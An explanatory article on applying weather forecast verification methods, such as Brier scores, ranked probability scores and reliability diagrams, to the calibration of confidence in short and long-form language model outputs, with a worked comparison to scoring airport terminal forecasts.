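# Assessing the Calibration of Long-Form AI Outputs with Forecast Verification Methods

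## What does calibration mean, and why is a paragraph harder than a single answer?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70 percent chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated. Meteorologists developed many of the methods for checking this, known as forecast verification, and researchers now apply several of them to language models. The methods carry over almost unchanged to a model's answer to a short factual question, which resembles a rain forecast, but they fit a paragraph much less well because it makes many statements at once.

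### Forecasts and outcomes

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event. The event needs a definition precise enough for anyone to determine later whether it happened. The outcome is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. In *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, the US National Weather Service (2007) defines a 30 percent chance of rain on Tuesday as a 30 percent chance that at least 0.01 inch falls at one particular point during a stated period, typically 12 hours, so rain that falls only elsewhere in town does not count.

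A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, since both rain and a dry day are compatible with "30 percent". Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and the usual way to display the result is a reliability diagram. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which is linked to the World Meteorological Organization, describes the diagram among its standard methods. Forecasts are sorted into bins by stated probability, and the diagram plots how often the event occurred in each bin against the stated probability. Points lie on the diagonal if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, below it if the probabilities were too high, and above it if they were too low. Each bin needs plenty of cases, and the illustration in the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* pools 16 years of forecasts for every model grid point over North America.

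Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who gives the base rate of 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Such forecasts lack resolution, which is the extent to which the observed frequencies differ between occasions with different forecasts. Suppose 50 of those days are drier, with rain on 5 of them, and the other 50 are wetter, with rain on 25. A forecaster who can tell the two groups apart, and says 10 percent on the drier days and 50 percent on the wetter ones, is just as well calibrated and far more useful.

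### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a rule that would not encourage forecasters to state something other than what they believed, which he called "playing the system." The Brier score for one forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome. The score for a series is the average, and lower is better. Brier summed the squared errors over both categories, rain and no rain, so the original score ran from 0 to 2. The form now common for yes-or-no events counts one category and runs from 0 to 1. The article's ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, or 0.095 on the newer one. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30 percent each time would have scored 0.42 on the original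 scale, or 0.21 on the newer one.

On the 100 invented days above, three ways of forecasting come out as follows.

| Stated on the 50 drier days (rain on 5) | Stated on the 50 wetter days (rain on 25) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.170 |
| 0% | 90% | 0.255 |

The forecaster in the bottom row separates the days as well as the one in the middle row, but exaggerates and scores worse than someone who knows only the base rate.

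To see why exaggeration does not pay, let q be the probability the forecaster really believes and p the one the forecaster states. The score the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting their true belief. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule with this property as strictly proper. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.30 if they report 1. Plausible alternatives can lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, the same person would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, and so would do best to exaggerate.

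A Brier score means little without the base rate of the events. A forecaster who always states the base rate b gets an average score of b(1 − b), which is 0.21 in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days and less than 0.05 where it rains on 5 percent. The forecaster in the dry town looks better but has shown no skill. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) warn in *Verification* that average scores are directly comparable when they refer to the same set of forecast situations, but may not be when the sets differ. Meteorologists also have a standard way of splitting the average Brier score into reliability, resolution and the uncertainty of the events themselves.

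The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not, and it penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. With natural logarithms, a 90 percent forecast for something that fails to happen scores 0.81 under Brier's rule and 2.30 under the logarithmic one. At 99.9 percent, the penalties are 0.998 and 6.91. At 100 percent, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite, so a single such error makes a forecaster's average infinite. The right choice between the two scores depends on how much harm a confident error does. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

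Some outcomes have more than two values, and the values have an order: dry, light rain, heavy rain. The ranked probability score (RPS) handles these by working with cumulative probabilities. For K ordered categories, let Fₖ be the probability the forecaster gives to category k or any lower one, and let Oₖ be 1 if the observed category is k or lower and 0 otherwise. Then

RPS = [(F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (Fₖ₋₁ − Oₖ₋₁)²] / (K − 1), where the last term is for k = K − 1.

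Some authors leave out the division. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the scoringrules software library, uses an example to show why the order of the categories matters. In a version adapted to rain, one forecaster is certain of a dry day, another is certain of light rain, and heavy rain falls. A Brier score summed over the three categories gives both forecasters 2. The RPS gives 1 to the forecaster who expected a dry day and 0.5 to the one who expected light rain, because light rain is closer to heavy rain. With only two categories, the RPS is the Brier score.

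### A short answer from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The finished text is a sampled response, and the same prompt may yield a different one next time.

Token probabilities are forecasts of wording. If each of 100 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the probability of that exact text would be about 0.00003, whether the text was true or false. Even a one-word fact can be worded in several ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that may name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", which spreads the probability of one answer over several strings. They therefore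 drew many responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models, which have learned only to predict the next token, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

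One can also ask a model directly for its confidence. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, prompted models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, and separately asked each question 100 times to see how often the same answer came back. Both stated confidence and answer frequency rose with accuracy, though the models of that time consistently overstated their confidence when asked for it. A stated percentage is itself generated text, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that it may reflect learned rhetoric rather than any internal uncertainty. We can still check its calibration, because the check compares the percentage with the outcomes regardless of how the model produced it.

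The questions in that 2024 study show how a short answer can resemble a rain forecast. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was too loose, since "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so the question had to specify a city or a company. The 0.01-inch threshold similarly specifies what counts as rain. The question is set before the model answers, there is one outcome, and the model assigns one probability to it.

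With that in place, the meteorologists' tools apply, and they show that newer models still have trouble with calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry, state its chance of settling each, and then try. Their results for 87 conjectures give in numbers what a reliability diagram would plot.

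| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The model's probabilities were far too high, although settling nine open conjectures is a striking result. The probabilities averaged 0.617 against a success rate of 0.103, and their Brier score was 0.351. Always saying 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and always stating the base rate, which nobody knew in advance, would have scored 0.093. The forecasts still had some resolution, because the share of problems solved rose with the stated probability until the last band, which held a single case. The model had also kept only problems it gave at least an even chance. This selection favours problems whose difficulty the model underestimated,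 so the gap between the stated probabilities and the success rate might be smaller on a list someone else drew up.

Results on multiple-choice questions are more favourable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 of them. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, while five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25 percent. A human volunteer answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini (70.5 percent against 82.7 percent) but scored almost the same, 0.105, by better distinguishing what they knew from what they didn't.

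*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that models reporting 90 to 100 percent confidence were right far less often than that, which is evidence of miscalibration. The paper also reports that in one arm of its test, models from six laboratories stated more than 80 percent confidence in 120 of their 167 wrong answers. This second figure does not measure calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model that gave 90 percent confidence to every answer would also have given 90 percent to all of its wrong ones.

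### What a paragraph changes

Suppose someone asks a model for a short life of a little-known scientist and receives this invented answer:

> Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish chemist from Uppsala. She took her doctorate at Uppsala University in 1938. Her thesis, on the corrosion of copper roofs, won the Bergman Prize. The prize money paid for a year in Zurich, where she met her husband, the engineer Paul Frey. She was an inspiring teacher and died in 1987.

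Asking how confident the model is in this passage is ambiguous, because the answer depends on how the passage is divided into claims. By one count, its five sentences contain twelve claims that a fact-checker could look up, plus a remark about her teaching that can't be checked against records. Another reader might divide the text differently. If she earned the doctorate in 1939, the second sentence has the wrong year and is false as a whole, but its other claim, about the university, is still true.

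A forecast of rain or no rain cannot be partly correct in this way. If each of the twelve claims has a 95 percent chance of being true, the expected share of true claims is 95 percent. If the claims are also independent, the chance that the whole text is free of error is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. Either number could be taken as the model's confidence in its answer, but they are forecasts of different events. A third possible target is the number of fully correct sentences, from none to five. Because this outcome is ordered, the RPS could score a forecast of it.

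The claims are also not independent. If the thesis won no prize, then no prize money paid for Zurich, and if the model has confused two chemists with the same name, most of the text may be wrong as a result. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a common way to treat a long answer, as a list of claims that each have their own confidence and true-or-false label. It requires each claim to be "independently verifiable", which means that a fact-checker can look it up separately. An error in one such claim may still make an error in another more likely, and *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists confidence over interdependent claims among the open directions for research.

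A paragraph also has no fixed list of questions to answer. A weather service has to issue a forecast for Tuesday whether Tuesday looks easy or hard to predict, but the claims in a paragraph depend on what the model includes. The model's response mentioned the prize and the marriage, and a second response to the same prompt might leave out both and describe her patents. Two models that write about the same chemist therefore make different sets of claims, and Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn against comparing averages in that situation.

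Researchers have often dealt with these difficulties by keeping answers short. Wei and colleagues write that they sidestepped the open-endedness of language models, and they leave open whether accuracy in short answers carries over to long ones. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, came closer to free text by training a model on about 52,000 questions without listed options, drawn from news reports up to April 2025. An example of the format, from a later news report, is the question of who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gave one answer, usually a name or a place, and one probability q. A correct answer earned 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², which is a point for being right minus the Brier score. This formula works only for a single answer that is either right or wrong, and they set long-form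 forecasts aside in their conclusion because "it is unclear how to grade these". *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), also excludes "non-scorable narrative commentary".

Some later work does grade long forecasts. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) evaluates weather reports written by a language model by extracting each report's claims and checking whether a reference report supports or refutes them. It also counts a claim in the reference as a miss if the model's report neither states nor contradicts it. These counts measure how much of a report is right and how much it leaves out. Grading probabilities attached to the report's statements would also require a scoring rule.

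## What can a confidence figure for a whole paragraph refer to?

Suppose a model returns a biography of Marta Lindqvist containing twelve claims, with the note "confidence: 70 percent". In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that such a figure could mean either a 70 percent chance that the whole answer is correct or certainty that 70 percent of the answer is correct. Under the first reading, seven in ten such biographies contain no errors, while under the second, every one contains three or four false claims.

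A rain forecast has a clear meaning because the weather service has defined the event. A confidence figure for a paragraph likewise needs an outcome that someone can observe, and the forecast must take a form that matches that outcome. Research on language models includes at least six such outcomes.

| Target | What someone observes | What the forecast must be | Which use calls for it |
|---|---|---|---|
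| Truth of each claim | A true-or-false label for every claim | One probability per claim | Deciding which statements to check, flag or delete |
| No false claim | One yes or no for the response | One probability | Using the text as it stands |
| Number or share of true claims | A count or a fraction | A probability for each count, or an expected value | Estimating how much correction a text needs |
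| Graded quality | A rating, for example from 0 to 5 | A probability for each rating | Choosing whether to accept an answer or ask a stronger model |
| The reader's answers | The correct answers to related questions | The reader's own probabilities for those answers | Judging text on which people will base decisions |
| Wording | The text the model produces | A probability for every possible text | Training a model, or measuring how much its responses vary |

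### From single claims to the whole text

People need a probability for each claim when they mean to act on parts of a text. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* argues that a user cannot tell from a response-level confidence of 0.7 which sentence to trust. With separate figures, the user can accept one claim, look for evidence on another and pass a doubtful one to an expert.

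A confidence figure still needs a stated unit, because researchers attach confidence to single claims, sentences and whole passages, as *LoVeC* (2025) notes. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded biographies from five models against Wikipedia, once by claim and once by sentence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72 percent of the claims were correct but only 46 percent of the sentences. Part of the gap may arise because they dropped subjective claims but kept every sentence. Even so, a confidence of 0.7 would be about right for one of these claims and far too high for one of the sentences.

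A confidence figure for a step in a chain of reasoning can also be ambiguous. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a step in which the model correctly spots an earlier mistake. The model may be more confident that it has found a mistake and, for the same reason, less confident that its solution will succeed. The figure could refer to its confidence in the step or in the solution.

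Someone who will publish a text unchecked needs the probability that no claim in it is false. The outcome is yes or no, so one error counts as much as ten. The same target suits tasks in which every part has to succeed. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools, has completed its task. It splits "the task succeeded" into conditions that must all hold. For example, to enrol an employee in health insurance, the agent had to open a case, set its status, link a survey and notify the employee.

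Some researchers fix this probability in advance and shorten the text to reach it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a method by Mohri and Hashimoto in which the user chooses α, and all the claims left in the output are true with probability at least 1 − α. The method needs a set of earlier responses with fact-checked claims, and a score for each claim, such as the model's confidence. As *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains, the method finds the highest score of any false claim in each earlier response, sets a threshold at a high quantile of these scores, and deletes every claim in a new response that scores below the threshold.

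With 99 earlier responses and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th lowest of the 99 scores. If the new response comes from the same source as the earlier ones, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it falls below the threshold, so all the false claims are removed. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this target at 90 and 95 percent. These percentages are success rates over many responses, not probabilities for any particular response, and a response that loses all its claims counts as a success.

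An editor who will check the text anyway may care more about the number or share of true claims. A full forecast gives a probability for each possible number of true claims, but many methods give only the expected share. *IntroConformal* (2026), which concerns answers about images, deletes claims so that the expected share of false ones among those it keeps is at most α. This is much weaker than a guarantee that every claim is true, although the paper's title calls it a factuality guarantee. For example, 100 responses that each contain exactly one false claim among 20 (5 percent) would meet a limit of α = 0.05, even though every response contains an error.

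### Quality, readers and wording

An answer can consist of true claims and still fail to address the question. Huang and colleagues therefore use a rating, which lets a judge weigh relevance and coherence along with accuracy. The model forecasts a probability for each rating. If it gives 10 percent to a 3, 60 percent to a 4 and 30 percent to a 5, it forecasts a 90 percent chance of at least a 4. Because judges may disagree about the same text, Huang and colleagues also treat the observed quality as a distribution over ratings. In one application, they let a small model keep questions when it was confident enough of a good rating and sent the rest to a more expensive model.

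*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the reader's forecasts instead of the model's. In its example, a doctor reads a clinical note from a model and then assigns a probability to each condition the patient might have. Those probabilities are the forecast, and the correct diagnosis is the outcome. The model counts as calibrated for this doctor if the doctor's forecasts are calibrated over many such questions. The same notes might lead to calibrated forecasts from one doctor but not from another who interprets "fairly sure" differently.

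One can also treat the text itself as the outcome, a single draw from all the texts the model might have written. The observation is then the wording, so nobody has to check any facts, and the model's token probabilities supply the forecast. Developers train base models on exactly this target. But the text's probability is a poor guide to its truth, because it is the product of the token probabilities, which is tiny for any long text. King and colleagues computed such products for agents' actions, using a second model's token probabilities, and got values near zero even on a set of programming tasks where the agents succeeded 73 percent of the time.

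A common way to adjust for length is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the L-th root of the product of L probabilities. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) use it for phrases and sentences in *LITCAB*. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the figure is 0.9 whether the text has 100 tokens or 1,000, and it is no longer the probability of the text or of any other obvious event. Liu and colleagues consider a single such figure unsuitable for a paragraph and compute one for the stretch of text behind each claim. Bouchard and colleagues compared the whole-response figure with the share of true claims in biographies and found a correlation of 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but close to zero for two Gemini models.

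### Five claims worked through

Even the three targets that depend only on which claims are true can give very different numbers. For example, a paragraph might make five claims about Lindqvist, each with a perfectly calibrated probability: she was a chemist (0.95), she studied at Uppsala (0.9), her thesis was on copper roofs (0.9), she finished it in 1938 (0.8), and it won the Bergman Prize (0.6).

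The expected number of true claims is the sum of the probabilities, 4.15, which is 83 percent of five. This holds whether or not the claims are independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

The chance that all five are true does depend on the links. If the claims are independent, it is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.37.

Without independence, the five probabilities only set limits. The prize claim is true in every case in which all five claims are true, so the chance of a fully correct text cannot exceed 0.6. For the lower limit, consider the chance that at least one claim is false. It cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances of error, since that sum counts cases with several errors more than once. The sum is 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.85, which leaves at least 0.15 for a text with no error. In general, for n claims with probabilities p₁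 to pₙ,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

King and colleagues prove this for the conditions of an agent's task and call the two ends of the range the Fréchet bounds. Either bound can occur. The table shows how many of 100 paragraphs with these five claims would have each number of true claims. Counts for the independent case are rounded to whole paragraphs.

| How errors are linked | 5 true | 4 true | 3 true | 2 true | 1 true | 0 true |
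|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 15 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They are independent | 37 | 44 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| They occur together as often as possible | 60 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the top row, the 85 errors fall in 85 different paragraphs. In the bottom row, they fall in only 40. All 40 give the wrong prize, 20 of them also give the wrong date, and 10 of those 20 also give the wrong university and thesis topic. Five of those 10 get her profession wrong as well, so every claim in those five is false.

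The claim-level figures are identical and calibrated in all three rows, yet the share of error-free paragraphs ranges from 15 to 60 percent. Claim-level confidence therefore determines the expected share of true claims, but not response-level confidence or the probability of each number of true claims. For example, the chance of at least three true claims falls from 100 percent in the top row to 90 percent in the bottom row. To narrow the range, we need to know how the claims are linked, such as how likely the claim about the prize is to be true if the date is right.

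A model may also state figures that no such link could produce. If it gives the five probabilities above and then 0.7 for the whole text, at least one of the six numbers is wrong, whatever the facts are. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites evidence that language models' probability judgments are incoherent in ways that resemble human ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing for incoherence, for example by checking whether confidence obeys the product rule on questions that break down into two steps. If a model fails, either its underlying beliefs are inconsistent or its stated figures misrepresent them, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

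### Naming the target of a calibration result

A calibration result means little unless researchers state what the confidence figure refers to. Suppose the claims are independent and a model assigns a confidence of 0.83 to each of 100 paragraphs. As a forecast of the share of true claims, this figure is calibrated, because the average share is 0.83. As a forecast that a paragraph has no error, it is 46 percentage points too high, because only about 37% of the paragraphs are error-free. Its Brier score is then 0.445, compared with 0.233 for a constant forecast of 0.37.

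Experiments show the same dependence on the target. King and colleagues combined the same confidence figures for an agent's conditions in several ways and compared the results with whether the task succeeded, using the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and success rate after sorting cases into bins. Over 192 runs of office tasks, the ECE was 0.13 for the product of the figures and 0.51 for their average. The average was slightly better at ranking successes above failures, so its larger error came from values that were too high for an event that requires every condition to hold. In the insurance example, conditions at 0.93 to 0.96 gave 0.71 for the main objective, and adding conditions on data integrity and company policy lowered the figure to 0.58.

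Bouchard and colleagues wanted to predict the share of true claims, and found that a simple average of the claim scores worked best overall. Using the lowest claim score instead reduced the correlation with that share by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, though they note that it may suit high-risk uses where any unsupported claim matters. They did not test multiplying the scores. Their result is compatible with King and colleagues' because an average is a natural forecast of the share of true claims but a poor forecast of whether every claim is true.

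A figure can look calibrated for a target it was not meant to forecast. On the programming tasks, King and colleagues tried the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the agent's final action. It averaged 0.69, close to the success rate of 0.73, and its ECE was 0.10, almost as good as the 0.09 of their own best version. But a randomly chosen success had a higher figure than a randomly chosen failure only 47 percent of the time, no better than chance. The calibration error was low only because the figures clustered near the base rate.

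## How do weather services check written forecasts that make many statements?

An airport forecast or a bulletin for ships makes many statements in a few lines, often with words such as "temporarily" or "later" in place of numbers. To check such a text, a weather service defines what each word predicts, then compares those predictions with measurements at fixed times. Meteorologists at the Met Office found that vague wording can improve an airport forecast's score under this method.

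### Reading an airport forecast

A terminal aerodrome forecast (TAF) describes the weather expected at one airport over 6 to 30 hours. Forecasters write it in an international code. *A complementary measure to assess temporal uncertainty within Terminal Aerodrome Forecasts* (Sharpe and Lanyon, 2020) gives this example for Manchester:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| EGCC 122300Z | Manchester Airport, issued on the 12th at 23:00 UTC |
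| 1300/1406 | Valid from 00:00 on the 13th to 06:00 on the 14th |
| 30006KT | Wind from 300 degrees (roughly north-west) at 6 knots |
| 5000 -RA | Visibility 5,000 m, light rain |
| BKN005 | Broken cloud (5 to 7 eighths of the sky) with its base at 500 feet |
| BECMG 1301/1304 | Becoming, between 01:00 and 04:00 on the 13th: |
| 9999 NSW SCT012 | Visibility 10 km or more, no significant weather, scattered cloud (3 to 4 eighths) at 1,200 feet |
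| PROB30 TEMPO 1304/1309 | With 30 percent probability, temporarily between 04:00 and 09:00 on the 13th: |
| 3000 BR BKN003 | Visibility 3,000 m, mist, broken cloud at 300 feet |

This message contains ten statements about wind, visibility, weather and cloud, and three terms that indicate when the statements apply or how certain they are. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) defines these terms in *Aerodrome Reports and Forecasts* (2025), a handbook for people who read and write the code. BECMG means that conditions will change at an unspecified time within a stated period of at most four hours, and that the new conditions will then prevail. TEMPO means temporary fluctuations that each last less than an hour and together fill less than half the period.

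PROB can take only two values, 30 and 40 percent. Forecasters state a change without a percentage if they consider it at least 50 percent likely, and leave it out if they consider it less than 30 percent likely. The handbook also warns against reading TEMPO as a 30 or 40 percent probability, because a forecaster who writes TEMPO is confident that the fluctuations will happen.

### From code words to outcomes

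Airports report their actual weather every hour or half hour, so a nine-hour TAF can be checked against 18 reports, and it needs a definite meaning at the time of each one. *Comparison of different scoring methods for TAFs and other probabilistic forecasts* (Harris, 2000) describes an earlier Met Office scheme that converted every term into a probability that the visibility or cloud base would be beyond a given threshold. PROB30 and TEMPO became 30 percent, and PROB40 became 40 percent. During a BECMG period, the probability rose in a straight line from 0 to 100 percent. By this rule, the Manchester forecast gives a 50 percent chance that visibility has reached 10 km by 02:30, halfway through the change.

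Harris entered the 18 probabilities and their outcomes in a table for each threshold and pooled the tables over 12 months. Each table contains the data needed to plot a reliability diagram, and the Brier score and the RPS can also be computed from the tables.

Converting TEMPO to 30 percent is consistent with the WMO's warning because the two statements concern different events. The forecaster is confident that visibility will drop at some point during the period, but the chance that it is low at 06:20 is much smaller because the poor spells fill less than half the time. A claim in a model's response can have the same ambiguity. "There were outbreaks during the 1950s" may be nearly certain even though an outbreak in any given year is unlikely.

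*TAF Verification* (Harris, 2002) compares several schemes from other services, including one that compares only the worst forecast conditions with the worst observed conditions in each three-hour block. That scheme is easy to explain to airlines, but forecasters disliked it because it ignored much of what they had written. Pooled tables score more of the content but need large samples, so they cannot be used to grade a single forecast. Harris also reports that everyone who uses such results wants one summary number, though they accept that no single score measures everything that matters.

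The scoring rule can even conflict with the forecaster's instructions. In Greece, the scheme in *A Verification Procedure for Terminal Aerodrome Forecasts* (Boucouvala and McCooey, 2025) counts "TEMPO rain" as correct if at least half the reports in the period show rain, and as partly correct if fewer do. Under the WMO's definition, temporary rain should fill less than half the period, so a forecast that comes true exactly as written is scored only "partly correct".

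In *Towards an improved analysis of Terminal Aerodrome Forecasts*, Sharpe, Bysouth and Trueman (2016) sorted visibility into several categories and matched the reports to the forecast as closely as the official definitions allow. The Met Office now uses this method. In the version below, the "alternative" is the category that the forecast gives after the code word.

| Term | What has to happen |
|---|---|
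| BECMG | The alternative occurs at least once in the period |
| TEMPO | The alternative occurs at least once, and for no more than half the period |
| PROB30 | The alternative lasts throughout the period, with 30 percent probability |
| PROB30 TEMPO | With 30 percent probability, the alternative occurs as for TEMPO |

Even a forecast that is a plain number may lack a clear definition of the quantity it predicts. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. The automated forecast of hourly wind speed gave a middle value for the wind on the hour, while the meteorologists who edited it aimed closer to the peak within the hour. Scoring revealed a difference between the two that had little to do with skill. The Bureau responded by defining a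 separate forecast for each quantity.

### Why a long TEMPO is hard to get wrong

The official definitions let forecasters choose how long a TEMPO lasts. In *TAF assessment using a score that penalises forecast uncertainty*, Sharpe and Lanyon (2018) note that a forecaster can improve the official score by overusing uncertain terms. This breaks no rule, but it makes the forecast less useful to an airline deciding when to land a plane.

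Sharpe and Lanyon's 2020 example is a nine-hour forecast for London City Airport, from 03:00 to 12:00. The main forecast is for visibility of 10 km or more, with a temporary drop (TEMPO) in rain to 7,000 m, one category lower. They compare three versions, in which the TEMPO lasts one, five or nine hours. With half-hourly reports, the one-hour version requires exactly one of two reports to be in the lower category, while the nine-hour version allows anything from one to nine of 18 reports.

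A hypothetical example shows how much easier a longer TEMPO is to satisfy. Suppose each report has a 10 percent chance of falling in the lower visibility category, independently of the others, and no report falls below that category. Real visibility is less erratic, but this assumption simplifies the arithmetic. The chance that all 18 reports fit the forecast is 3 percent with the one-hour TEMPO, 28 percent with the five-hour one and 85 percent with the nine-hour one, even though the forecaster knows no more about the weather in any of these cases.

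### Turning TEMPO into a probability

Sharpe and Lanyon's remedy is a second score based on how much probability the forecast gave to each category at each report. A TEMPO of n hours covers 2n half-hourly reports. The alternative category appears in at least one and at most n of them, so the main category appears in i of them, where i is a whole number from n to 2n − 1.

They assume that these n values of i are equally likely. If the main category appears i times, the chance that any particular report belongs to it is i/(2n). Averaging over the possible values of i gives

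P(main) = (1/n) × [n + (n + 1) + … + (2n − 1)] / (2n)

= (1/n) × [n(3n − 1)/2] / (2n)

= (3n − 1)/(4n).

The second line uses the fact that n evenly spaced numbers add up to n times the average of the first and the last. If no category lies between the main one and the alternative, the alternative gets the remaining probability:

P(alternative) = 1 − (3n − 1)/(4n) = (n + 1)/(4n).

For a five-hour TEMPO, the main category could appear in 5 to 9 of the ten reports. The average is 7, so the main category has a probability of 0.7 and the alternative has 0.3, the same 30 percent as under the older Met Office rule. The alternative's probability is 0.5 for a one-hour TEMPO and falls towards 0.25 as the period gets longer.

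The score is an RPS, averaged over all 18 reports. Because the two categories here are neighbours, the RPS for one report (without the division by K − 1) is the squared difference between the probability of the lower category and the outcome. If one of the ten reports in the five-hour period falls in the lower category, it adds (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 to the total, the other nine add 0.3² = 0.09 each, and the eight outside the period add 0. The total is 1.30, and dividing by 18 gives 0.07. The same pattern of reports, with the one low reading inside the TEMPO period, reproduces Sharpe and Lanyon's scores for all three versions.

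| Length of TEMPO | Reports allowed in the lower category | P(main) | P(alternative) | Official RPS | Second RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 of 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 hours | 1 to 5 of 10 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 9 hours | 1 to 9 of 18 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0 | 0.10 |

All three forecasts are perfect under the official reading. The second score differs among them because a longer TEMPO extends the forecast's uncertainty to more reports at which nothing happened.

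For larger drops in visibility, Sharpe and Lanyon split the probability (n + 1)/(4n), giving (n + 3)/(8n) to the alternative and (n − 1)/(8n) to the categories in between. They do this because visibility falling from 10 km to 3 km passes through the values in between, and they do not want to count a report of one of those values as an error. For a PROB30 TEMPO they multiply both probabilities by 0.3. In the Manchester forecast, the five-hour PROB30 TEMPO then gives 0.06 to the category containing 3,000 m, 0.03 to those in between and 0.91 to the main category. The probability of a departure from the main category at any one time is therefore 9 percent, rather than the 30 percent in the text.

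### Why the official score stays in charge

Sharpe and Lanyon do not propose replacing the official score with the second one, because the second is deliberately based on a misinterpretation of the forecast. A forecaster who writes TEMPO is saying that a change will occur at some time during the period, but the second score treats the term as a 30 percent chance of the change at every report. If the change occurs, the forecast was right, and the forecaster used the term as the WMO intended.

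Another reason may be that if services relied on the second score alone, forecasters who expected only a brief drop and could not time it would do better to leave it out, although pilots would want to know about it. With one low report among the 18, a forecast without the TEMPO would score 1/18, or 0.056, which is worse than the well-timed one-hour TEMPO but better than the five-hour or nine-hour version. Including the five-hour TEMPO scores better than leaving it out only if at least two of its reports are low.

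Used alongside the official score, the second measure helps show whether a forecaster's good results come from skill or vague wording. It can also be used to identify airports whose forecasts are unusually uncertain, and to compare forecasters with ensemble models, which produce probabilities directly by running many versions of a forecast.

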